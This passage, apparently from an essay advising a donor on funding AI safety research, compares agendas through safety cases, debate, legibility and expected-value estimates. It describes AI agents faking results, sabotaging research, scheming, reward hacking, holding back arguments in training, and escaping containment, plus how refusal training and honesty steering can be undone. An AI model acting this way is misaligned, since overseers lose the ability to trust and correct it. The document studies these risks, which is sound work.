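Later studies support the basic warning, but the correlations they report vary. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability. It measured general ability with ratings from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which Ren and colleagues had examined as a measure of alignment. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its misalignment measure in 21 models, but only −0.16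 when the sample was expanded to 40. Models of similar ability from different companies also got different safety scores. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety-specific training reduced vulnerability substantially more than general scaling would predict.

So safety work can achieve things that scaling doesn't, and a correlation calculated in 2024 may not hold for the models of 2026. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help with weapons that GPT-2 couldn't have described, which could also change the correlation. The donor's researchers would have to recalculate the correlation for their own benchmark whenever an important new model comes out.

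### Aligned with whom?

Even if the research doesn't speed anything up, and works perfectly, a system that does what its user wants will do it for a user who wants to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine this problem for AGI, which they assume would be powerful enough to dominate humanity. Their starting point is roughly this:

1. If the AGI is misaligned, it may take power for its own purposes.
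2. If it is aligned with some group of people, they can use it to take power over everyone else.
3. People can't carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't reliably do what they want.
4. Success at alignment therefore lowers the risk of a takeover by AI and raises the risk of a catastrophe through misuse.

They don't think the last step follows from the meaning of "aligned". An AGI aligned with everybody would leave no outsiders to oppress. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to take over but not enough to run a coup for someone. And a system's goals might match its users' goals now without continuing to match as those goals change. A dictator needs them to continue matching, since he will want to revise his plans.

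They think the trade-off is plausible for the methods people actually use. RLHF and constitutional AI, a variant in which a language model gives the feedback, can both train in whatever behaviour the trainer prefers. The inventors of constitutional AI acknowledged that it makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". Both methods usually make models more helpful and honest, qualities that someone planning an attack would also want. Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around this, and anyone who can retrain the model can undo that training cheaply.

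A third method, representation engineering, is close to the donor's project and works much like the steering that Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can use it to strengthen the pattern in a model's activations that goes with honesty, but others can use it to weaken that pattern. If the donor's detector works by finding such a pattern, it could help people make a model more deceptive. For now, only a model's developer could do this, unless the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public.

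An alignment method that also makes misuse easier could lower or raise the total risk, depending on the size of each effect. If it lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 6% and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 4%, the total risk falls from about 12% to about 10%. If the chance of misuse rises to 8% instead, the total rises to about 14%.

According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, some kinds of work may avoid the trade-off. Robustness research aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it meets hostile prompts or unfamiliar situations, which doesn't make it easier to give the system new goals. (If its goals were already bad, a very robust system would be harder to correct.) They also recommend AI control methods and, above all, governance. Outside risk assessments, clear liability for harm, checks on customers and less racing between companies should reduce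 the risks of both takeover and misuse. A bigger government budget for alignment research wouldn't avoid the trade-off, because much of the money would go to the methods that cause it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that their case is speculative. Companies make models helpful because customers pay for it, so, as with RLHF, safety researchers may add little to that part of the danger. To test whether alignment training increases the danger, a controlled study could give volunteers a dangerous task, some with a model before alignment training and others with the same model after it. The studies that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite instead compare people who have a language model with people who have only the internet. Two early ones found no significant difference in the quality of plans for a biological attack, though company reports from 2025 suggest that models have since become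 more useful for such work.

The donor's researchers could give the detector to trusted evaluators without publishing the pattern it relies on. That would make misuse harder, but fewer people could check whether the detector works.

### Fixing what leaders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) argues that work on legible safety problems has low or even negative value. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, so that they probably won't deploy a system until it is solved. An illegible problem is one they overlook or can't follow, so they may well deploy the system anyway. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai considers making an illegible problem legible almost as good as solving it.

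Here is an invented example. A company's model has a known fault that researchers will fix in four years, or in three if the donor helps. It also has a hidden fault. Each year before deployment adds 10 percentage points to the chance that somebody fixes the hidden fault, and if nobody has, there is a 50% chance that deployment ends in catastrophe. If the company waits for the known fault to be fixed, then:

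- Without the donor, it deploys after four years and the risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%.
- With the donor, it deploys after three years and the risk is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%.

Her money makes things worse, even though it pays for a real solution to a real problem.

The most common reply was that leaders don't wait. One commenter recalled that in 2025, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. So suppose that the company will deploy after three years whatever happens, and that the known fault, if it is still there, has its own 20% chance of causing a catastrophe:

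| | Without the donor | With the donor | Effect of her money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait for the fix | 30% | 35% | 5 points worse |
| Leaders deploy after three years regardless | 1 − 0.65 × 0.8 = 48% | 35% | 13 points better |

On these numbers, she does harm only if the chance that leaders would wait is above 13/18, or about 72%. Dai's remedy also depends on leaders being willing to wait. If they ignore the faults they already understand, explaining another one won't delay deployment, though it might attract more researchers to the problem.

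A second commenter worried less about false confidence than about methods that solve a visible problem by making a hidden one worse. The main example was RLHF, since a model trained that way might only learn to look good. Christiano had already answered a version of this charge. He argued that people can still train models without RLHF when they want to study the original fault, and that if RLHF didn't exist, they would have covered up the same problems with cruder fixes. He also thought that some obscure problems can be tackled only after simpler ones. Dai responded by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

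Several readers asked for examples. Dai listed his own in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, including people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before anyone relies on them for safety research. A sceptic had suspected that many such problems are neglected for good reason, or could wait until people have an AGI that accepts correction. That may be true of some problems on the list, and a problem being obscure is no evidence that it's important.

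The donor could check the record of past releases. If companies often hold a model back over a stated safety problem, then release it soon after fixing that problem, Dai's worry is justified. If they release models despite known faults, it mostly isn't. Her detector might be the kind of work he favours, because it could show leaders lies they didn't know about. The danger begins when a company trains away the detected lies and announces that its model is honest. The researchers can make this less likely by reporting with each result which kinds of lies the detector misses.

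### The doomed climber

A philosophical argument goes further and applies even to safety measures that work as intended. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones. It would be wrong to give it to her. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

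1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (They suggest counting anything directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you expect things to be.
3. You expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people adopt safety measures than if they don't.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

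It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this partly as a puzzle, and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't object to locking doors or sterilising surgical instruments, because these precautions don't make burglars or scalpels more powerful.

The first premise looks the weakest. Suppose that an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one a million. Without a safety measure, the early failure happens, and there is a chance r that people learn enough from it to prevent the late one. With the measure, the early failure doesn't happen, and there is a chance s that the measure prevents the late one too. The expected deaths are:

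- Without the measure: 10,000 + (1 − r) × 1,000,000
- With the measure: (1 − s) × 1,000,000

The measure saves lives if s, its chance of preventing the later disaster, is greater than r − 0.01, where r is the chance that an early disaster would prevent the later one. If r is 10%, for example, s only has to exceed 9%. But if the later disaster is certain despite the measure, s is zero, and the measure does harm whenever r is above 1%. The argument therefore depends mostly on assuming that safety measures can never prevent the later disaster.

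Cappelen and colleagues support that assumption with three arguments. First, safety depends on fallible people and devices. Second, safety requires increasing precision, while almost any use of great power can do damage. Third, even if AI strengthens protection and destruction equally, chance will sometimes favour destruction, which needs to prevail only once. These are good reasons to expect that safety will never be perfect, but an imperfect safeguard can still hold. If the chance of failure is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of ever failing is less than 2%. Whether people can reduce the risk that fast is an open question, and the premise assumes that they can't.

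The authors also doubt that people would learn quickly enough from AI failures, because the lessons have to pass through the same fallible institutions. If they're right, r is small as well, and letting the early failure happen gains less. They concede that they can't conclusively refute someone who thinks the larger, later disaster would make humanity give up AI for good, though they consider this view somewhat naive.

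The danger is still real. A company whose safety measures prevent small accidents may take its clean record as a reason to give its systems more power. It would be evidence of this harm if small accidents became rarer while the worst ones became more severe, and companies cited their clean records when they expanded their systems' capabilities.

Researchers can try to learn from small failures without waiting for people to get hurt. Christiano wants them to create miniature versions of the dangerous behaviour in the laboratory, for instance by training a model that behaves well until it has a chance to cheat. One commenter objected that the most realistic versions would need the same abilities as a dangerous system, so building them would advance capabilities. This objection is a reason for researchers to start with weak models and stop when they have learned enough.

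Cappelen and colleagues also allow for measures that make a fall both less likely and less harmful, such as handles fixed to the rock, which the climber can grab as she falls. The donor's detector could work like either chalk or a handle. If a company uses it only to remove the small lies that would have made customers wary, customers will trust the model with more, and a big lie will do more damage. The detector can limit that damage if it also runs after release and an alarm cuts off the model's access to money and computers.

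## Writing out the full argument: safety cases and research plans

To judge whether the detector will act as chalk or as a handle, the donor needs to know who will run it, on which systems, and what will happen after an alarm. So far she has had to work out these steps herself, as Daniel Dewey did when he reconstructed the case for HRAD. She could instead ask the three researchers to write out the full argument from the danger to their project, including the steps they can't yet defend.

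### A list, a story and a questionnaire

In January 2020, Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher then at MIRI, gave a talk at Stanford about his cruxes, the beliefs that would change his choice of work if he gave them up. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (Shlegeris, 2020), he recalls the argument that impressed him at fifteen. The argument was that powerful AI would transform the world, nobody knew how to align it, and almost any goal it had would lead it to kill everyone, so somebody should research alignment. He later found this suggestive, but thought nobody would build a car on reasoning like it. For example, the argument left out timing. If AI was 500 years away and people would be running scanned human brains on computers in 20 years, AI safety could wait.

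Shlegeris recommended writing out the story from end to end, with a question mark wherever you have no justification. If you believe a step only because clever friends do, you should write that down too. His own list begins with three beliefs:

- AGI would be a big deal if it appeared in a world like ours. This depends on the price. At $500,000 for an hour of average human brainwork it would change very little, but at $10 it would change a great deal.
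- AGI is plausibly less than 50 years away, and will probably arrive before anything else that upsets everyone's plans. He was about 70% confident that it would come within 50 years. If he learned that it couldn't, he would reconsider his career.
- People can do useful technical work on the problem before AGI exists.

He called the last of these "kind of sketchy" and gave two arguments against it. He said nobody needs to campaign for enough food on the first spaceship to Mars, because the crew won't want to starve. He could also hardly name a case of people usefully solving a technical problem decades ahead, and the closest was encryption that will withstand quantum computers. He then argued the other side, saying that people can already work on easier versions of the problem. He wouldn't know how to safely use even an infinitely fast computer to find a new drug, and he said aligning real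 machine-learning systems can't be easier than that.

Someone who disagrees with Shlegeris can now say exactly where they disagree. He wrote the list to describe what persuaded him, not what should persuade everyone, and it didn't become a standard form.

In his 2021 post *How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, Evan Hubinger argues that anyone who proposes a way to train a safe system should provide a "training story". This describes how the finished model should work inside and explains why the training would produce that model rather than another that scores just as well. For a program that recognises cats, the goal might be a model that uses roughly the same visual cues as people, and the explanation would cover why those cues are the easiest thing for it to learn from the pictures.

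This would be hard for the donor's researchers. Suppose a company trains its model to avoid setting off their detector. The researchers want this to produce a model that reports what it believes, but it could instead produce one that lies in ways the detector can't see. They would have to explain why they expect the honest model.

Training stories had some success on safety forums. Several people summarised the method, one rewrote OpenAI's alignment plan as a training story, and *Summarize an Alignment Proposal in the form of a Training Story* turned the method into an exercise. Researchers seem to have used training stories more to analyse other people's proposals than to accompany their own.

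In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika (2022) provide a questionnaire for researchers to examine their own papers, with five completed examples. They ask how the work is meant to reduce existential risk, which hazards or failures it directly affects, and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They also ask how it might speed up general AI capabilities, a question that neither Shlegeris's three beliefs nor a training story covers. Some later papers by Hendrycks and his collaborators included a completed questionnaire, but this didn't become a normal part of machine-learning papers.

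A researcher can fill in the sheet without showing that her answers fit together. For example, she can name deception as the failure and a takeover as the scenario but leave out the steps between them.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and aircraft have written them for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

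A safety case begins with one claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. It also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence. The writer therefore has to explain how each step connects to the next, which the questionnaire doesn't require.

A developer can make three main arguments that an AI system is safe: that it is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it could do serious harm but won't. The last is an alignment safety case. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published the first detailed sketch of one, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Completing the argument would take future research, and they wrote the sketch partly to find out what that research should be.

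### How debate would train a model

Geoffrey Irving, one of the four, had introduced debate in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. They intended it for questions where people can't judge answers well enough to reward the good ones.

Training rewards whichever of the two AI debaters convinces the judge. A wrong answer should have a weak point, which the opponent is rewarded for finding. If honest answers win more often, both debaters should learn to give them. In the sketch, the judge is a model that imitates human judges, since people couldn't read every debate.

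A long argument can contain too many claims for a judge to check, so in a debate the judge checks only one. Suppose an answer depends on ten smaller claims, each of which depends on ten more, and so on for five levels. The bottom level then has 100,000 claims. At each level the debaters choose one claim they disagree about, and the judge decides only the last one. Irving and his co-authors compared this to Go, where a single game between strong players is evidence of who is better, even though it is only one of a vast number of possible games.

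In theory, debaters with unlimited computing power and perfect play who can cross-examine each other could lead a judge of limited ability to the right answer, even on questions whose proofs are exponentially long. Real debaters have limits, and a dishonest one can exploit them. For example, it might defend a false answer in 1,000 small steps, one of which is wrong, when neither debater can work out which. If the honest debater has to point to the mistake, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly. Safety researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

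Buhl and colleagues based their sketch on a new set of rules called prover-estimator debate. The prover, Alice, breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability. Bob can therefore doubt an argument without finding the mistake. If the conclusion needs all 1,000 steps, the steps are independent, and Bob gives each a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion gets

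0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 37%

At 99.99% for each step, however, it gets 90%, so a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point turns a probably false answer into a probably true one. The rules work only for questions where such small changes don't affect the result, an assumption called stability. On other questions the method returns no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often.

### A safety case for one research agent

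The sketch concerns an AI agent, slightly better than humans, that does AI research inside a company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. The worry is that the agent will sabotage research, for example by faking results. A second copy of the agent, which advises staff but can't run code, would need its own safety case.

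The top claim is that using the agent in this way won't lead to an unacceptable outcome. Four claims support it:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible, so that neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, while people use the agent.
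4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

To defend the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose that the company keep debating the agent's actions and retraining it while it works. If the company retrains the agent every 100 actions and no action can do more than $1,000 of damage, an agent whose behavior gets worse can do at most $100,000 of damage before the next correction. But if a single action could release the agent onto the internet, even frequent retraining might come too late.

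The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions the agent would need for sabotage to succeed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and an average of 5 (0.5%) are bad. If sabotage takes 20 bad actions and they occur at random, the chance of 20 or more in one run is about 1 in 3 million. But if the agent can continue a plan across four runs, the average rises to 20 and the chance to 53%. This is why the company has to reset the datacentre, and why Buhl and colleagues list interference with the reset as a defeater.

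A scheming agent wouldn't misbehave at random. A rate of 0.5% over fifty runs could also mean 250 bad actions in one run and none in the others. The company would have to notice and retrain the agent partway through that run.

### From missing evidence to research problems

Buhl and colleagues left some of the evidence boxes in their diagram empty, much as Shlegeris recommended question marks. The gaps led to research problems, including these:

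| What they need to show | What could make it false | What researchers could do |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters use their best arguments in training | A model avoids a winning argument so that training won't reinforce it | Train one debater further against an unchanging opponent and see whether the opponent starts to lose |
| An honest debater can beat an obfuscated argument | Neither debater can find the mistake | Design better rules and prove that they work |
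| Small changes in probability don't alter the answer | Many research questions resemble the 1,000-step example | Measure how often this happens, or find rules that don't need stability |
| Judges don't make the same mistake again and again | People have shared biases, or the model that imitates them gets them wrong | Hold trial debates on questions with known answers |
| Debaters can't win by changing the meaning of a word | The judge sees only one claim at the end of the path | Combine the new rules with cross-examination |

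The first problem, exploration hacking, shows how writing out a safety case can make a research problem much clearer. A researcher worried about deceptive models might set out to detect scheming, which is hard to define. For this safety case, she only has to show that the model isn't passing up large rewards in training. That is still difficult, and nobody knew how to do it reliably when the sketch came out. The problem is worth solving only if the judge rewards the right answers, because otherwise trying harder for reward could make the model worse.

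The sketch became the basis for the alignment part of the AI Security Institute's research agenda. It concludes that its own argument isn't strong with current techniques. It describes exploration hacking as a major gap and says good human judgement will probably be one of the hardest things to secure. It also casts doubt on whether debate can settle every research question, since an experienced researcher may know that an idea is promising without being able to argue for it step by step.

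### What researchers have learned since

In June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the new debate rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They proved that an honest debater can win with roughly as much computation as its opponent if the question is stable. The proof filled one of the gaps and made it more important to find out whether real questions are stable.

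Experimental support for debate is mixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which judges heard either a debate or a single AI adviser. Judges did better with a debate than with an adviser that had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But Buhl and colleagues noted that debate had helped mostly when debaters could see information that the judge couldn't, such as the text of a story. The safety case depends on debate helping when debaters are more capable than the judge, even if everyone has the same information.

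Some evidence also suggests that honest debaters have an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models persuaded judges best when they defended what they believed. But models could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments when they argued against their beliefs. A judge easily impressed by elaborate arguments might therefore reward the wrong side.

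*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main result in its title. The result supports using human judges but counts against replacing them with a cheap model. The sketch relies on such a replacement, though it would require testing that the model judges as people do.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with ordinary training on feedback from an AI. The models trained by debate did less reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The paper on human and AI judges calls this the first evidence of its kind. It also reports that Wells and colleagues improved accuracy in mathematics by training debaters with a weaker AI judge, but that the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

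Kenton and colleagues list topics for later work, including tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically and behaviour such as scheming and deception. So the argument that debate rewards correct answers is stronger than it was in 2025, at least where researchers can check the answers. But these results don't show whether a capable model would hold back its best arguments.

### Starting from assumptions about AI progress

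Buhl and colleagues started with one system and worked down to the missing evidence. In April 2025, Google DeepMind started with the future of AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose lead author was Rohin Shah. He had earlier complained that the field lacked good accounts of how people would arrive at AGI. The paper sets out five assumptions and uses them to choose research:

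1. Advanced AI will come from today's methods, mainly large neural networks with a lot of data and computing power. Researchers can therefore learn from current models.
2. AI abilities won't stop at the human level. People will need help to supervise systems that outperform them, and debate is one way to provide it.
3. Nobody knows when such systems will arrive, but they could come by 2030. The company therefore favours safety measures it could put into use at short notice.
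4. Progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do much of the research. Safety researchers may have to use those systems too, in order to keep pace.
5. Capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps as computing power and research effort increase. Researchers can therefore test safety methods on weaker systems and correct their mistakes.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind researchers had already stated the assumption that a system can learn its users' intentions accurately enough. That assumption is about whether their method works, whereas the five from 2025 are mostly about the world in which people would use the method.

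A critic who expects a sudden jump, or a new kind of AI, can see which parts of the 2025 plan would be weakened. The plan's assumptions about speed and smoothness are also in some tension. If ten small steps take ten years, researchers have a year to study each one. If AI systems take the same ten steps in ten weeks, progress is just as smooth for a given amount of effort, but researchers have only a week to study each step.

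DeepMind's plan is less useful than a safety case for deciding whether a particular system is safe enough to use, or what evidence would show that it is. A donor could sensibly ask for both a research plan that states its assumptions about AI progress and a safety case that makes the argument about a specific system.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an aspiration because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

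The documentation would cover how the model is trained, contained and monitored. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), another member of the team then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run stops automatically. The company should also be ready to pause if someone finds a new security hole that undermines the case.

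The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by the public, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advanced to each new stage. Later that month, it asked other companies to agree on common limits, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building more powerful systems, and the first limit would concern how reliably they can monitor a model.

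A safety case of this kind supports a decision about one training run. It isn't a guide to which research to fund, though it does create demand for some kinds of research. For example, OpenAI wants monitors that catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, so the lie detector would provide useful evidence if it caught lies that people miss when they read a model's reasoning. The researchers could then name the claim their work would support and the people who would rely on it.

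### What a written argument can miss

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared it had missed serious design flaws. Most of them had assumed that an aircraft with a thirty-year record was safe anyway.

An AI safety case could look complete and fail in the same way. Before July 2026, a careful author might have considered whether each of OpenAI's agents could escape, but not what 1,200 of them would do together. Buhl and colleagues include a claim that they have found all the relevant ways to fail, which they would support with expert opinion. Expert opinion is weak evidence for this claim, because experts can't rule out dangers they haven't thought of. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*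 (2026), has the same worry about lists of risks in OpenAI's guidelines. He thinks full compliance with the guidelines would put the company far ahead of current practice but still wouldn't make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

People also overlook dangers when they write nothing down, and then critics have less to work with, so requiring a dissenting report seems a good idea. Buhl and colleagues also suggest combining arguments that don't depend on each other. If debate training and a set of behavioural tests each have a 30% chance of missing the danger, and their failures are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time. If each still has a 30% chance overall, but there is a 10% chance that a shared false assumption makes both fail, both will miss it about 14% of the time.

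People who write a safety case may also want a particular answer. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (2026), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that two employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the July attack. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that models could come out on time. Executives now hold the vetoes, which help only if at least one of them is willing to delay a run.

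Outside reviewers could help, if companies let them see enough. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tried giving researchers from METR and Redwood Research access to its safety systems, but METR said the company redacted some of the findings METR could share. The article is mainly about three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, two of whom, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had co-written an early paper on safety cases for scheming models. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this, and worry that the company will use the affair to close a channel for independent oversight.

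In OpenAI's favour, it paused training in September and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and it lost ground to competitors by doing both. People with an interest in a conclusion also don't always make flattering arguments for it. Irving helped invent debate, yet he and his co-authors published a long list of reasons why their case for it wasn't ready.

Even a sound safety case for one system may not show what research the next one needs. Buhl and colleagues assume an agent that can do little harm with any one action. If a single action could cause a disaster, they can't rely on retraining the agent after a mistake, so their third and fourth claims both fail. They admit that the most dangerous systems will probably be like this. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) add that AI researchers tend to write safety cases once a system exists, whereas other industries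 use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

Buhl and colleagues reply that a modest agent could do research that makes later ones safer, and that some of their evidence may carry over. They also suggest using debate to screen possible actions before the agent acts. These hopes are reasonable, but someone who funds debate because of them relies on a further argument that nobody has written out in the same detail.

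### The debate agenda on one page

Richard Ngo's warning about basic research applies here too, because a donor who insists on a complete argument will turn away people who are honest about what they don't know. She can avoid this by accepting question marks, as Shlegeris did, and asking what would remove them. For debate, her page might look like this:

| What she asks | Answer for debate | How well supported? |
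|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong? | An AI research agent fakes results or hides flaws, and people can't tell | Plausible, since agents have already broken rules in pursuit of a score |
| In which system and setting? | A language-model agent, slightly better than humans, in an offline datacentre | An assumption |
| Why alignment research? | Security can contain the agent but can't show that its research is correct | A good argument |
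| How would debate help? | Training rewards each debater for exposing the other's mistakes, so honest answers win | A proof for stable questions, and early experiments |
| Who has to act on it? | The company must train with debate, keep checking the agent's work and accept that some questions get no answer | ? |
| What is the weakest claim? | Capable debaters won't hold back their best arguments | ? |
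| What would progress look like in a year? | Researchers catch models that they have trained to hold back, and new debaters can't fool the judge | People can test both now |
| What would count against it? | More capable debaters fool the judge more often, or most research questions turn out to be unstable | People can test both now |
| How could it do harm? | Debaters become more persuasive, or a company trusts research that it should have checked | ? |
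| Will it work for the next system? | Not without a new argument, if one bad action could cause a disaster | ? |
| What would her money add? | It depends on what the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and others will do anyway | ? |

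## Comparing agendas and dividing effort among them

The donor could fill in the whole page on debate, find every answer convincing, and still not know whether to fund it. The AI Security Institute might run the same experiments without her money, or funding the lie detector might do more good for the same amount. To choose well, she has to compare what one more grant would add to each agenda.

### A rough estimate for one agenda

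An agenda reduces the risk only if several conditions all hold, so she can estimate each one and multiply. These are invented figures for the lie detector:

| Condition | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| AI systems that lie to their supervisors would cause a catastrophe | 10% |
| The research applies to the systems that companies build | 25% |
| The researchers succeed | 20% |
| Companies use the detector | 50% |
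| Share of the risk from lying that it then removes | 30% |
| Nobody else would have built it in time | 50% |

The product is

0.1 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.000375

which is 0.0375 percentage points. Each figure assumes that the conditions above it hold, so the 50% for companies is the chance that they use a detector that works on their own systems. From the product she subtracts any harm, for example from bringing dangerous systems forward.

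With 8 billion lives at stake, 0.0375 points comes to 3 million lives in expectation. That sounds decisive until she does the same sum for debate. Suppose that debate addresses the same failure, with a 50% chance of applying, a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance that companies use it. It would then remove 40% of the risk, and there is again a 50% chance that nobody else would do the work. Debate comes out at 0.03 points. Here is what happens when she changes one figure at a time:

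| Change | Lie detector | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0375 | 0.03 |
| Lying is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe | 0.075 | 0.06 |
| The detector has a 15% chance of applying, not 25% | 0.0225 | 0.03 |
| The detector also does 0.04 points of harm | −0.0025 | 0.03 |

Doubling the danger from lying doubles both estimates, so their order doesn't change. The size of that danger would matter if she were comparing the detector with work on a different failure, such as resistance to shutdown. A modest change in the chance that the detector applies puts debate ahead, and a small harm makes the detector worse than having no detector.

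The harm is subtracted separately, so it doesn't grow with the danger from lying. If that danger is 20% and the harm is still 0.04 points, the detector is worth 0.075 − 0.04 = 0.035 points. Evidence that lying is more dangerous can therefore make building the detector worthwhile again, though debate would still be worth more.

### How wrong the estimate could be

Four decimal places make the estimate look more accurate than it is. Suppose each of the six figures is equally likely to be half or double its true value, and the errors are independent. The errors cancel out in only 31% of cases. The estimate is wrong by a factor of 4 in 47% of cases, and by a factor of 16 or more in the other 22%. Errors of this size are realistic, given how widely researchers' answers varied in the 2020 survey.

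The donor therefore shouldn't prefer the detector just because 0.0375 is more than 0.03. But a comparison can be more reliable than either estimate on its own, since an error about the danger from lying affects both agendas equally. She can also use the sums to decide what to investigate. If the choice depends on whether the detector's chance of applying is 15% or 25%, she could spend a week asking people who build models about that before looking into the other figures.

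Simple multiplication also goes wrong when one condition depends on another. Say there is an even chance that future models will hide their lies well. If they do, lying has an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the researchers have only a 4% chance of success. If they don't, the figures are 2% and 36%. The averages are still 10% and 20%, which multiply to 2%. The correct figure is

0.5 × 0.18 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.36 = 0.72%

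So the detector is worth little more than a third of the original estimate, because it tends to work where people need it least. Dependence can also raise an agenda's value. If future systems resemble the ones researchers can experiment on, the research is more likely to succeed and its results are more likely to apply.

Someone who dislikes an agenda can also lower its estimate by adding steps. If a critic splits one step with a 70% chance into two and gives each 70%, their combined chance falls to 49%. When the donor compares two agendas, she should divide them into the same steps.

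### What one more grant adds

The estimate treats the detector as something that either exists or doesn't. In reality, other people already work on lie detection, and her three researchers would only make success a little more likely. If they raise the chance from 20% to 21%, her grant is worth

0.1 × 0.25 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0000375

or 0.00375 points. She no longer needs the chance that nobody else would do the work, because the increase from 20% to 21% already allows for what others do.

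An agenda can therefore be valuable as a whole and still be a poor use of the next grant. Daniel Dewey came close to this view of HRAD. He wanted the work to continue but was ambivalent about funding more of it.

### Spreading effort

By the earlier rule, one more researcher on an agenda is worth about k / N, where N is the number already there and k reflects how much progress the problem allows. If k / N is higher in one agenda than in another, moving a researcher to the first will help, so the best split makes k / N equal across agendas. For example, if one agenda has a k of 3 and another has a k of 1, then 75 out of 100 researchers should work on the first and 25 on the second, even though the second is only a third as promising. An agenda with a negative k should get no researchers.

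Not knowing how hard alignment is gives people another reason to spread their effort. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the company's "portfolio approach" on these grounds. Anthropic thought it very difficult to predict even the next few generations of AI, so it planned for three scenarios:

| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods, such as RLHF and constitutional AI, are already largely enough | Faster beneficial uses of AI, and perhaps help for policymakers with misuse and shifts in power |
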